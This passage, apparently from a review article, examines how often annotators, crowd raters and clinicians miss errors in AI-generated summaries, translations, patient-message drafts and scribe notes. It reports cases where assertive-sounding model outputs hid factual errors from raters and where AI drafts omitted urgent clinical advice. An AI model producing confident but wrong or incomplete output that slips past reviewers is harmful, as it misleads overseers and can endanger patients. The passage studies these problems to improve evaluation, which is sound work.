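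Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions detected 16 of the hard cases, compared with 11 for the researchers working alone. They also flagged 59% of the summaries that the first freelancers had accepted. In at least one case, however, a suggestion led them to see an error that was not there. Because no group's verdicts were fully reliable, Subbiah and colleagues reviewed and merged the results of all three methods to produce their final labels.

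Newer models wrote unfaithful summaries less often, but their errors were harder to catch. Of the 33 summaries by older models (Davinci-3, ChatGPT and Claude 2), 15 were unfaithful, and all three freelancers caught the error in 9 of those. Of the 63 summaries by newer models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3), 20 were unfaithful, but only 5 of those had an error that all three caught. The newer models also summarised longer stories, averaging 849 words compared with 610, which may explain part of the difference.

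Asking for one verdict on a whole summary can also hide errors. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators apply the strict rule, under which one inconsistent sentence fails the summary, or accept a summary when most of it is right. They used five language models to score each sentence of the summaries in four datasets. If annotators applied the strict rule, their verdicts should follow the lowest sentence score in each summary. The verdicts instead correlated better with the average score with all five models in two datasets, and with three of the five in the other two.

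HaluEval, one of the two datasets with the clearest results, is weak evidence about human accuracy because Ding and colleagues attribute its labels to ChatGPT. Better evidence comes from a manual check of sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labeled "faithful". Outside HaluEval, an annotator confirmed 37 of the 51 flagged sentences as real errors.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the pattern as a tendency to forgive isolated errors, but annotators who overlook errors would produce a similar pattern. If an annotator has a 40% chance of noticing each wrong sentence, they will flag 40% of summaries with one wrong sentence and 78% of those with three. Their verdicts will therefore partly follow the share of wrong sentences even if they never knowingly accept an error. Researchers would need to ask annotators which errors they noticed to tell these explanations apart. Some studies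 avoid the problem by not asking for an overall verdict. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) scores each summary by the percentage of its sentences that are consistent.

### Going back over the labels

Nahum and colleagues re-examined 160 examples from each of four consistency datasets. Language models judged the examples, and where they disagreed with the original label, two of the researchers judged the example again without seeing either verdict. In the summaries from Maynez and colleagues, 16.9% of the original labels were wrong, despite the trained annotators and the kappa of 0.70. Error rates in the other three datasets, which cover dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrases, ranged from 6.2% to 21.2%. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody re-examined the labels that the models agreed with.

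About 58% of the wrongly labelled examples in those datasets were in fact consistent, so the original annotators had raised more false alarms than they had missed errors. The untrained crowd workers whom Nahum and colleagues hired for comparison tended instead to miss errors. Of the examples that all three workers accepted as consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. The workers' kappa was 0.07, even after the researchers had rejected almost half of the submitted work.

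Peisakhovsky and colleagues re-examined 1,650 summaries from DeFacto. They asked a language model to suggest as many errors as possible, then reviewed the suggestions themselves. Of the 500 summaries that the original workers had labelled consistent, 128 (26%) contained at least one error. The number of known errors in the dataset rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. When two people reviewed the same 150 examples, their agreement was 0.73 (kappa).

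In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking datasets, several of which are based on summaries. They found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. Their review cut the number of statements labelled unsupported from 869 to 693 and slightly raised the number labelled supported, so most corrections must have removed false alarms. Peisakhovsky and colleagues mostly found errors missing from the original annotations, but those were what they had set out to find.

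All three projects used language models to select what people would recheck, so an error that models tend to miss could survive the review. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that the models they tested most often missed additions that were true but not in the source. When people replaced these additions with false alternatives, such as a different British city for London, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the changed versions. It seems to have missed the original additions because they matched its background knowledge, which is the same mistake an annotator makes with "the Norwegian capital".

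### Missed errors or real ambiguity

When two annotators disagree about whether a summary is consistent, either one of them has made a mistake or the case has no clear answer. Nahum and colleagues had their two experts discuss the examples they disagreed on, which raised agreement from 76% to 93% and kappa from 0.49 to 0.85. Of the labels that changed, 69.3% went from consistent to inconsistent, usually because one expert had found an error that the other had overlooked. Even though these examples were among the hardest in the datasets, most disagreement seems to have come from missed errors. Missed errors may explain less of the disagreement than this suggests, though, since two people who are trying to agree may settle a doubtful case that they would otherwise have left open.

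Seo and colleagues let annotators mark cases as debatable. Two people read a language model's argument against each of 344 suspect labels and answered whether the argument was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable. If both found nothing debatable, the case counted as a labeling mistake when they agreed the argument was correct, and as a model error when they agreed it was incorrect. After a second round to correct annotators' slips, all other cases counted as ambiguous. These were the largest group, with 159 cases, compared with 117 labeling mistakes and 68 model errors.

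Part of the difference comes from what each project counts as an error. In the largest group of ambiguous cases, 38%, the source was incomplete or indirect, for instance when the statement gave a person's full name and the source did not. Peisakhovsky and colleagues count an added first name as an error, so an annotator who accepts it has missed an error in their dataset but made a defensible choice in the other.

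Disagreement among annotators is a poor guide to which cases are ambiguous. Ding and colleagues re-examined some labels from FaithBench (2025), a dataset with separate categories for harmless additions and for cases on which readers may disagree. One summary said that the golfer Camilo Villegas tied a record by scoring two holes-in-one. Of the four annotators, two called this questionable and one called it harmless. The summary was wrong, because according to the source the record was for the five holes-in-one that all players made that day. Another summary gave 2014 as the year of a Booker Prize shortlist. Every annotator accepted it, although the source identified the year only as the prize's 46th.

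## Human quality ratings when generated text approaches human quality

Developers usually compare two systems by having people score each system's outputs, or choose the better of two, and averaging the results. Raters who miss most errors can still pick the better system, provided they notice more errors in the worse one's outputs. But as both systems approach the quality of human writing, these evaluations lose their discriminative power, the ability to tell a better system from a worse one.

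### Why good systems are hard to rank

Suppose that a rater compares two systems' answers to the same request. If the rater sees an error in only one answer, they choose the other. If they see errors in both or in neither, they choose at random. The better system then wins a share of the comparisons equal to

½ + ½(d − f)(b − a),

where a and b are the error rates of the better and the worse system, d is the rater's detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. (This assumes that the rater judges each answer independently.) A rater who flags correct and wrong answers equally often will split the votes evenly, however different the systems are.

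As systems improve, the difference between their error rates usually shrinks, and the detection rate also falls if the remaining errors are subtler. In this example, the better system always makes half as many errors as the worse one, and the rater raises no false alarms.

| | Older systems | Newer systems |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 20% and 40% | 10% and 20% |
| Detection rate | 50% | 40% |
| Better system's share of the votes | 55% | 52% |
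| Comparisons needed | 783 | 4,903 |

The last row is the number of independent comparisons that give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level. For a true preference p, the standard formula is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the distance between p and 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A 60–40 preference takes 194, and a 51–49 preference takes almost 20,000.

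Much of the noise comes from forcing raters to choose when they see no difference. If the raters in the example could declare ties and the analysts dropped them, evaluating the newer systems would take about 540 comparisons instead of 4,903. A survey of evaluation methods, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), recommends that statistical analyses handle ties, because two systems may differ on very few examples. But raters who see no error may choose the answer with the nicer style instead of declaring a tie.

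Rating scales also have a ceiling. A rater who has given one output full marks can't show that the next is better. If most outputs from two systems get full marks, any difference between the systems' ratings comes from the few outputs that don't.

### Studies too small to see a difference

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons between a new model and its best rival, all from papers at a 2019 conference on language processing. In 69% of the comparisons, people rated 100 or fewer outputs, and the most common design had three people rate each output.

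Card and colleagues simulated that design with realistic variation among raters and outputs. With three raters and 100 outputs, it had too little statistical power to detect a true difference smaller than about a fifth of the scale. Even when raters and outputs varied little, detecting a difference of a twentieth of the scale required at least ten ratings per output.

Three ratings of each of 100 outputs give less information than 300 independent ratings, because raters tend to mark down the same bad outputs. If ratings of the same output have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 ratings give about as much information as 150 independent ones. The example would therefore need either a different request for each of its 783 comparisons or more comparisons.

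Small studies also exaggerate the differences they find. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer one of two chatbots. A study of 25 people has only about a 30% chance of detecting that preference. The result is significant only if at least 18 of the 25 (72%) prefer the better chatbot, so every significant result in its favour overstates the true 65%.

### Telling GPT-3 from a person

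A bigger sample does not help if raters cannot tell human text from machine text. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowd workers whether a person or a model had written short passages from stories, news articles and recipes. Each worker read five passages, and any machine-written ones came from just one model, either GPT-2 (2019) or the much larger GPT-3 (2020). Workers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, where guessing would score 50%.

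Workers made 1,950 judgements in the GPT-3 experiment, so the margin of error is about two percentage points. They called roughly two thirds of the passages human, although only half were. They were about as confident as the workers who saw GPT-2's text, choosing "definitely" about half the time.

Clark and colleagues classified the reasons in 150 of the workers' explanations. Of these, 47% were about form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and only 25% were about content. Most of the rest were about what machines can or cannot write. Workers disagreed about whether spelling mistakes were a sign of a human author or a machine.

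New groups of workers then received brief training. Written advice on what to look for raised accuracy to 52%, comparing human and machine passages side by side raised it to 53%, and three practice passages with the answers explained raised it to 55%. Only the last improvement was significant overall, and it was not significant within any single type of text. The practice passages also doubled the share of workers' reasons that concerned content, to 50%, so workers were looking at more useful evidence but gained little accuracy from it. An accuracy of 55% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.25.

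Workers can do better when the task makes them look for specific problems. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (Dou, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) introduced Scarecrow, a method in which workers highlight each problem in a paragraph of news, assign it one of ten types and explain it. Workers first had to pass a paid training course and test, and they did not know whether a person or a model had written each paragraph. When every model used the same generation settings, workers marked more errors in GPT-3's paragraphs than in human ones.

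This shows that workers' inability to tell GPT-3's text from a person's in one experiment was not evidence that GPT-3 generally wrote as well as people. Scarecrow's workers might still have failed on Clark and colleagues' passages, which were generated with different prompts and settings.

Each worker had a low to moderate chance of spotting any given error, so Dou and colleagues had ten people annotate every paragraph. If each person has a 15% chance of noticing an error, three people will find it 39% of the time and ten people 80% of the time. However, combining their marks also adds more false alarms. Dou and colleagues describe the marks as mostly accurate, and for redundant text the other nine workers had also marked 88% of the words that any one worker marked. For violations of common sense, the figure was 17%. Either the other nine often missed real errors of this kind, or many of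 the marks were mistaken.

Even this method stopped separating GPT-3 from people under the best generation setting, in which the model always chose the most likely next word but avoided repetition. Workers marked about as few errors in these paragraphs as in human ones. GPT-3 may really have matched people over a single paragraph, at least in the errors that ordinary readers can recognise. But workers were to mark a fact as wrong only if they knew it was wrong. Claims they would have had to look up went into a separate category, which Dou and colleagues did not count as errors, so a plausible but invented name would not have counted against the model.

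### The translation parity dispute

Machine translation researchers had already been arguing about parity for several years. In 2018, Hassan and colleagues announced that their system for translating Chinese news into English had matched professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of the human and machine translations.

A study can fail to find a difference because there is none, because the study has too few ratings, or because the raters can't see the difference. To support a claim of parity, researchers need to rule out any difference large enough to matter. If raters are truly split 50–50, a standard equivalence test needs about 5,350 comparisons for an 80% chance of ruling out a preference as large as 52–48 in either direction. Even then, the result shows only that these raters have little or no preference when they judge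 the texts in this way.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators compare the system's translations with the human ones, both as isolated sentences and as whole articles. One group saw the Chinese source and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning. Another group saw only the translations and chose the one in better English. The table shows how often they preferred the human translation, excluding ties.

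| | Single sentences | Whole articles |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the source's meaning | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Better English | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

Only the 46% did not differ significantly from an even split. Readers of whole articles can notice errors that don't show in single sentences. In one article about an app, the human translator consistently called it "WeChat Move the Car", while the system called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who saw only one of those sentences might have found the name odd but couldn't have noticed the inconsistency.

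The 178 judgements of whole articles are weaker evidence of a difference than 178 independent judgements would be, because four translators judged the same 50 or so articles. Agreement between the translators was also low, with kappas of 0.13 to 0.32. The system translated each sentence separately, which made inconsistent names likely. Judging whole articles may therefore do less to distinguish human translations from those of newer models that process the entire text.

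A later paper, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), examines how the results of such tests depend on who the raters are, what context they see and how the reference translations were produced. It warns that the studies supporting crowd workers as raters had tested older, weaker translation systems.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared crowd workers with professional translators on 2,000 segments of Chinese news, each translated by two people and eight systems. Crowd workers and one group of professionals scored every translation from 0 to 6. Another group of professionals marked the errors in each translation. Most major errors counted for 5 points and most minor ones for 1, so a lower error score is better.

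| Translation | Crowd score | Professional score | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| THUNLP | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |
| Online-B | 4.83 | 3.89 | 5.85 |

The crowd's average scores for all ten translations fell between 4.83 and 5.11, near the top of the scale. The THUNLP system came first, and one of the human translations came seventh. Both groups of professionals ranked the two human translations highest. Since one of these groups used the same scale as the crowd, much of the improvement must have come from using professional raters rather than from having them mark errors. Crowd workers did better on translations from English into German, where they ranked two of the three human translations first and second.

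A difference of 0.3 points on the scale corresponded to a 47% higher error score for VolcTrans, the best system by error marking, than for the better human translation. Freitag and colleagues chose the weight for major errors partly because it separated the systems well, but the human translations also rank first when only major errors are counted.

Professionals had trouble distinguishing small differences too. Their average scores for seven of the eight systems were within 0.08 points. So this study is good evidence that those systems had not reached human parity, but weak evidence about which was best.

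### When style hides errors

Raters who can't easily check an answer may judge it by how confident it sounds, a systematic error that a larger sample does not remove. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers look for errors in models' summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The models had hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and uncertain in others. The researchers checked a subset themselves as a stand-in for experts. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

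| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the assertive outputs, while the researchers found the most there. If the researchers were right, the crowd detected at most about 9% of the errors in assertive text, compared with at most 57% in uncertain text. Adding more crowdworkers would only have made the wrong ranking look more certain.

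The researchers' own ranking is not well established, though. Their percentages correspond to about 6 of 48 uncertain outputs and 14 of 57 assertive ones, and chance could produce a difference of that size. They also knew what the study was about, and the uncertain outputs tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. But the gap between crowd and researchers on assertive text is much too large for chance to explain.

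Taking the crowd's majority verdict probably made the workers look worse at detecting errors. In a related experiment in the same study, Hosking and colleagues took the majority verdict of four workers and averaged ties. If each worker independently notices an error 20% of the time, this procedure records it only about 10% of the time. Dou and colleagues' method of keeping every mark would record it 59% of the time with four workers, but would also produce more false alarms.

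The workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and in the related experiment they gave lower ratings to answers meant for a different request more than 97% of the time, so they were not simply careless. Attention checks like these show that raters read the text, but a rater can easily pass them and still miss a wrong date. An evaluation used to claim parity would need a more demanding check, such as planted errors as subtle as the differences it is meant to detect.

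Factual errors can also have little influence on quality scores. In the related experiment, a separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The average scores for four models and the human-written reference texts were all between 3.49 and 3.79. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 8.3% of the human texts, a higher rate than for any of the models. Some of those errors may have been real, but the crowdworkers missed so many errors elsewhere that this is not good evidence that the models were more accurate. The small influence of factual errors on scores matters for more than rankings, because developers also train models on scores like these.

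*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) reported a similar problem in models trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Raters liked the imitations, although the models' factual ability had not improved to match.

### Separating newer systems

Most of these studies tested models that are now several generations old. *FiRE* (Gao, Yang et al., 2026) tested somewhat newer ones on translation from English and Russian into Chinese. Three annotators compared pairs of translations on faithfulness to the source, fluency, consistency of style and overall quality, with ties allowed. After practice rounds, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.57 to 0.81, and was lowest for style and highest for faithfulness in translations from Russian.

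This agreement is much higher than in Läubli and colleagues' study. Gao and colleagues attribute it to explicit criteria and pairwise choices, which they consider easier than giving absolute scores. The choice of systems probably also helped, because they ranged from a small translation model to GPT-4o, released in 2024, and large differences in quality are easy to agree on. The annotators declared the fewest ties on overall quality, perhaps because it combines all of the criteria or because a general impression is easier to form than a judgement about faithfulness.

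Agreement on individual pairs is not enough to rank similar systems. The dataset has about 1,600 pairs for each language, spread over 15 combinations of systems, or roughly 100 per combination. That is enough to detect a 65–35 preference between two systems but not a 60–40 one. The results also can't show whether annotators could tell apart systems newer than GPT-4o.

Error rates from newer models give some idea of how hard that would be. Ding and colleagues found clear errors in 6% of GPT-5's summary sentences. The table shows how much data researchers would need to detect the improvement if a rival model halved this rate to 3%, with the same 80% power and no false alarms.

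| Detection rate | Forced choices between two sentences | Sentences to check from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8,700 | 750 |
| 50% | 35,000 | 1,500 |

Counting errors takes far less data than forced choices because raters don't have to choose arbitrarily between two correct sentences. It is also less affected when raters miss errors. Halving the detection rate doubles the number of sentences needed for counting errors, but quadruples the number of forced choices needed. This advantage depends on raters missing errors equally often in both models' outputs. If one model sounded more assertive, raters might miss its errors more often, as in Hosking and colleagues' study, and counting errors could favour the worse model.

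GPT-5's summaries had almost three disputed sentences for every clear error, so the choice between two models like it may depend more on how the annotation guidelines treat disputed sentences than on which model makes fewer mistakes.

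## Clinicians reviewing AI-drafted messages and notes

Most people who rated generated text in the quality studies had no special knowledge of its subject, and the errors they missed harmed nobody. Doctors who check AI drafts know the field and often know the patient, and they are usually the last to read a reply before the patient does. If expertise and responsibility were enough to catch errors, these doctors should catch most of them.

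### Two kinds of draft

In the United States, nearly 90% of health systems let patients write to their doctors through an online portal. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes portal software that shows an AI-drafted reply below the patient's message. The doctor can use the draft, edit it or write a reply from scratch. To judge the draft, the doctor needs the patient's message, the medical record and a knowledge of medicine.

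An ambient scribe is a tool that listens to a patient's visit and drafts a clinical note, which the doctor edits and signs. The doctor was present for everything the note should contain, but mostly has to check the draft from memory, because listening to a recording or reading a transcript would use up much of the time the scribe saves.

### Why omissions are hard to see

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of errors of commission, where a note includes something wrong, and omission, where it leaves something out. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, one draft note wrongly said that the patient had diabetes, and another left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Doctors rated both errors 4 out of 5 for potential harm.

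A doctor who reads "diabetes" in a draft note can ask whether it is true. To catch an omission, the doctor has to remember what the patient talked about and check whether the note mentions it, because every sentence in the note may be true. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, listed the core facts that doctors and patients had established in a set of consultations and found an average of about 25 to 33 per consultation. If a draft leaves out two of 25 facts, the doctor reads 23 correct statements, none of which shows that anything is missing.

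Partial omissions can be even harder to notice. About a third of the facts in the notes Fox and colleagues examined appeared in more than one place. If a scribe drops a finding from the examination section but still refers to it in the conclusions, a reader may assume the finding is recorded elsewhere in the note.

Some errors of commission are relatively easy to catch. Fox and colleagues report that two of three commercial scribes described a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations. A doctor who reads such a note carefully will know that no examination took place.

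Language models have the same difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works for the AI evaluation company Composo, removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. They then had models score each flawed note and its clean version. Across eight setups, the models scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one had been removed. (Ties count as half, so guessing would give 50%.) The models answered without reasoning first, and might have done better if they had.

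Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, instead of looking for omissions directly. One version caught 25% of the notes with omissions and flagged 3% of the clean ones, while another caught 37% and flagged 6%. Both versions had a d′ of about 1.2, so the second caught more mainly because it flagged notes more readily. A doctor with a transcript could follow the same procedure, but it would take much longer than reading the note.

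Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

### Doctors editing flawed replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors correct errors in AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each worked through 18 patient messages with AI drafts, and four of the drafts contained errors.

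Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four. According to the medical reference service epocrates, between 13 and 15 doctors failed to correct each error adequately. Only five responded to the child's ketoacidosis, although primary care doctors presumably know that it is an emergency. A lack of medical knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain most of these misses.

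Some doctors edited a flawed draft without removing the error. Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% of the 20 doctors, or seven to nine, sent the flawed drafts without any edits. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, four to eight must have changed something else in the draft.

In a survey after the task, 95% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Since only one doctor had addressed every error, at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had sent a reply with an error in it.

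Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. This is plausible, but every doctor in the study worked from drafts, so it is hard to tell how much the drafts contributed. Some doctors might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug without a draft. The study also reports no false alarm rate. Doctors may reword a correct draft to make it warmer or shorter, so an edit does not necessarily mean they thought they had found an error, and d′ cannot be calculated from the results.

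Fox and colleagues cite this study as a sign that people, unlike language models, do not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of each kind. But only four drafts contained errors, presumably two of each kind, which gives 40 readings per kind. With so few readings, a true difference of 20 percentage points could easily go undetected.

The omissions were also unusually easy to spot, because the patient's message described the symptoms on the same screen as the reply that failed to address them. A doctor who signs a note several hours after a visit has no such reminder and may well miss omissions more often.

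### How a draft changes the reply

A draft can influence what a doctor thinks of saying, as well as contain errors. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had six radiation oncologists reply to messages from fictional cancer patients. The oncologists first wrote their own replies, then edited GPT-4 drafts until they were fit to send. Each oncologist handled 26 messages at each stage.

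The oncologists also assessed the drafts, and Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that 58% were acceptable without editing. In 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1%), the oncologist thought the draft posed a risk of severe harm if left unedited, and in one assessment a risk of death. Hu and colleagues describe this as about 7% of the drafts, but 56 of the 100 drafts had two assessments each, so some of the 11 assessments may refer to the same draft.

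Most of the dangerous drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or did not make the urgency clear. Biro and colleagues' drafts about the blood clot and the ketoacidosis had the same fault. A reviewer who checks the medical facts in such a draft one by one may find them all correct.

The replies that oncologists wrote unaided averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts were closer in content to GPT-4's drafts than to the oncologists' own replies. GPT-4's drafts contained more patient education and self-care advice than the oncologists' replies, but less often included instructions to come in or the doctor's next steps.

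Agreement between the oncologists on the content of a reply rose from a kappa of 0.10 to 0.52 when they worked from AI drafts. Chen and colleagues suspect that the oncologists adopted the model's assessment instead of using the draft to express their own. The rise does not show whether the replies got better or worse, because doctors who accept the same bad draft also agree.

Some of this influence is probably harmless or even useful. A busy doctor may be glad to keep several sentences of sound advice they would not have had time to write. But they may also leave out telling the patient to come in, which they would have done without a draft. They could agree with every sentence in the draft and still send a worse reply than they would have written themselves. Chen and colleagues' 7.1% describes the drafts before editing, so it does not show how often the oncologists removed the danger.

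### When finding errors is the task

Biro and colleagues' doctors were answering messages. In other studies, clinicians were looking for errors, and most of them seem to have found more.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured how many omissions clinicians found when they reviewed AI-written medical summaries. In another 2026 experiment, cited by Fox and colleagues, Shen and colleagues measured how many errors 12 radiologists caught. Ben Abacha and colleagues had two doctors check clinical notes, but the published results give the doctors' accuracy rather than their detection rates.

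| Study | What the clinicians checked | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Draft replies to patients | About 33% |
| Bedi and colleagues | Medical summaries with omissions | 50% |
| Shen and colleagues | Radiology | 62% on average (42% to 92%) |
| Ben Abacha and colleagues | Notes with one wrong detail or none | At least 60% for one doctor, 45% for the other |

The detection rates in the last row of the table are estimates based on the doctors' accuracies of 80% and 72%. In the full set of test notes, 51% contained an error. If the doctors saw the same mix and raised no false alarms, all of their mistakes were missed errors. Any false alarms would mean they missed fewer errors, so their true detection rates may be higher.

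These doctors had some advantages over doctors at work. Every error was a substitution, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug, so it appeared in the text. In the notes from real hospitals, each error also had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

The range in Shen and colleagues' results matters as much as the average. A radiologist who catches 42% of errors misses about seven times as many as one who catches 92% (58% versus 8%).

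*RadMatch* (2026), a project on evaluating radiology reports, gives a more favourable picture of radiologists. Researchers planted errors in reports, and two of four radiologists read each report. The radiologists logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in those with three or four, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. They logged only three errors in 32 readings of clean reports. The gap between planted and logged errors grew as more were planted, perhaps because readers search less thoroughly once they have found a few. Because these figures are only counts, some of the logged errors may not have been the planted ones.

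### Clinicians disagree about what is missing

A detection rate for omissions depends on who decides what the text should have included. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 for this, marking a source sentence as an omission if it was important and the summary did not cover it. GPT-5's labels agreed with clinicians' labels almost as well as the clinicians agreed with each other.

Even so, the definition of an omission was broad. GPT-5 marked nearly half of the source sentences as omissions from the summaries of hospital stays that Bedi and colleagues used to develop their system. The summaries were about a seventh as long as their sources, so they could hardly have included all of them. Clinicians who missed half of the omissions may sometimes have been right to think that a sentence did not belong in the summary.

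Clinicians often disagree about whether an omission matters. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that software had found in 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one of them judged the omission clinically meaningful in 141 cases, but both did in only 71. Radiologists can also disagree with experimenters about which errors matter. *RadMatch* planted errors that were all meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant.

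Bedi and colleagues also tested whether software can help reviewers find omissions. Their system scores each sentence in the source for its importance and for how likely the summary is to have left it out, then highlights those that exceed a threshold on both. The researchers set the thresholds using example documents so that, with 95% confidence, the system would fail to highlight at most 15% of the omissions in an average document.

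Clinicians found 60.3% of the omissions themselves with the highlights and 50.4% without them, and the highlights did not make them take longer. The paper's headline figure of 79.0% also counts omissions that only the system found, which would reach the final summary only if clinicians acted on the highlights. The study covered just 75 reviews, and Bedi and colleagues call it preliminary.

The highlights are less useful for long documents. In the main tests, the system highlighted 29% of the sentences in consultation transcripts but 62% of those in hospital-stay records. A doctor who has to reread 62% of a record saves little time and gets little guidance about which gaps matter.

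### Wrong advice and experienced readers

Dratsch and colleagues tested how much a clinician's experience helps, which none of these comparisons shows. Radiologists classified mammograms (breast X-rays) after seeing a suggested category. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among the least experienced readers, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the most experienced. Accuracy rose with experience, as one would expect if detection depends on the competence gap, but even the most experienced readers were wrong in more than half of these cases.

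The radiologists in this experiment received simulated advice in the form of a category rather than drafted text. They could also compare the advice with the image, whereas a doctor reading a draft note usually has only a memory of the visit. The percentages therefore cannot be applied to notes or messages, although experience might have a similar effect.

In *Augmentation or erosion*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed studies of AI support for diagnosis and concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weakly designed ones. One of the studies found that wrong advice from AI misled even doctors trained to use it.

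Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Deference therefore cannot fully explain how doctors use AI, since they sometimes disregard correct suggestions as well as adopting wrong ones. The teaching experts in *EduPanel* similarly gained little from good scores.

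### Notes in daily use

Over two months in 2024, 31 doctors who volunteered for a UC Davis pilot used an AI scribe in their own clinics to produce 7,545 notes, and assessed 356 of them. They reported omissions in 18% of the assessed notes, invented information in 11.5%, and details from the conversation that the scribe had included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. About 5% of the notes contained an error that could have caused serious harm if the doctor had not corrected it.

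These figures include only the errors that the doctors noticed. Nobody compared the notes with recordings of the visits, so a doctor who overlooked an error reported a clean note. If doctors notice half of all omissions, as in Bedi and colleagues' study, and no note contains more than one, the 18% would mean that 36% of the notes had an omission. Taylor and colleagues' finding that 94.7% of the notes were free from significant errors has the same weakness.

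Self-reports can also make drafts look worse than they are. The survey defined an omission as information the doctor would have included in their own note, which covers personal preference as well as error. Omissions made up 45% of the problems the doctors reported, a smaller share than in any of the three audits Fox and colleagues cite. This could mean that doctors overlook omissions more often than auditors do, but the scribes and definitions also differed.

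Hospitals can collect editing rates far more easily than error reports. For 960 of the UC Davis notes, the scribe's vendor supplied the percentage of words that the doctor had changed. The median was 9%, and doctors left 15% of the notes unedited. Averages for individual doctors ranged from 2% to 69%.

These numbers do not reliably measure vigilance, because a doctor can correct a dangerous dose by changing one word, or rewrite a third of a note purely for style. A doctor may also leave a note unedited either because they checked everything and found no mistakes or because they did not read it. The pilot's ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of the words, although they gave a perfect score to all 26 notes they assessed. The internists changed only 9.5%, and some of the notes they assessed scored as low as 1.4 out of 4.

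To measure how many errors doctors miss, researchers would have to compare both the AI draft and the signed note with a recording of the visit. Any error that appears in both is one the doctor failed to correct. Taylor and colleagues recommend comparing AI notes with recorded transcripts in future work, but as a way to improve their survey.

### Messages in daily use

In the live trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed, staff usually used between 12% and 20% of the replies that AI drafted for them, although the share reached 36% in a later phase of one trial. In that trial, only 2.6% of drafts were used with few or no edits. These staff seem far more cautious than the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment, more than a third of whom sent each flawed draft unedited.

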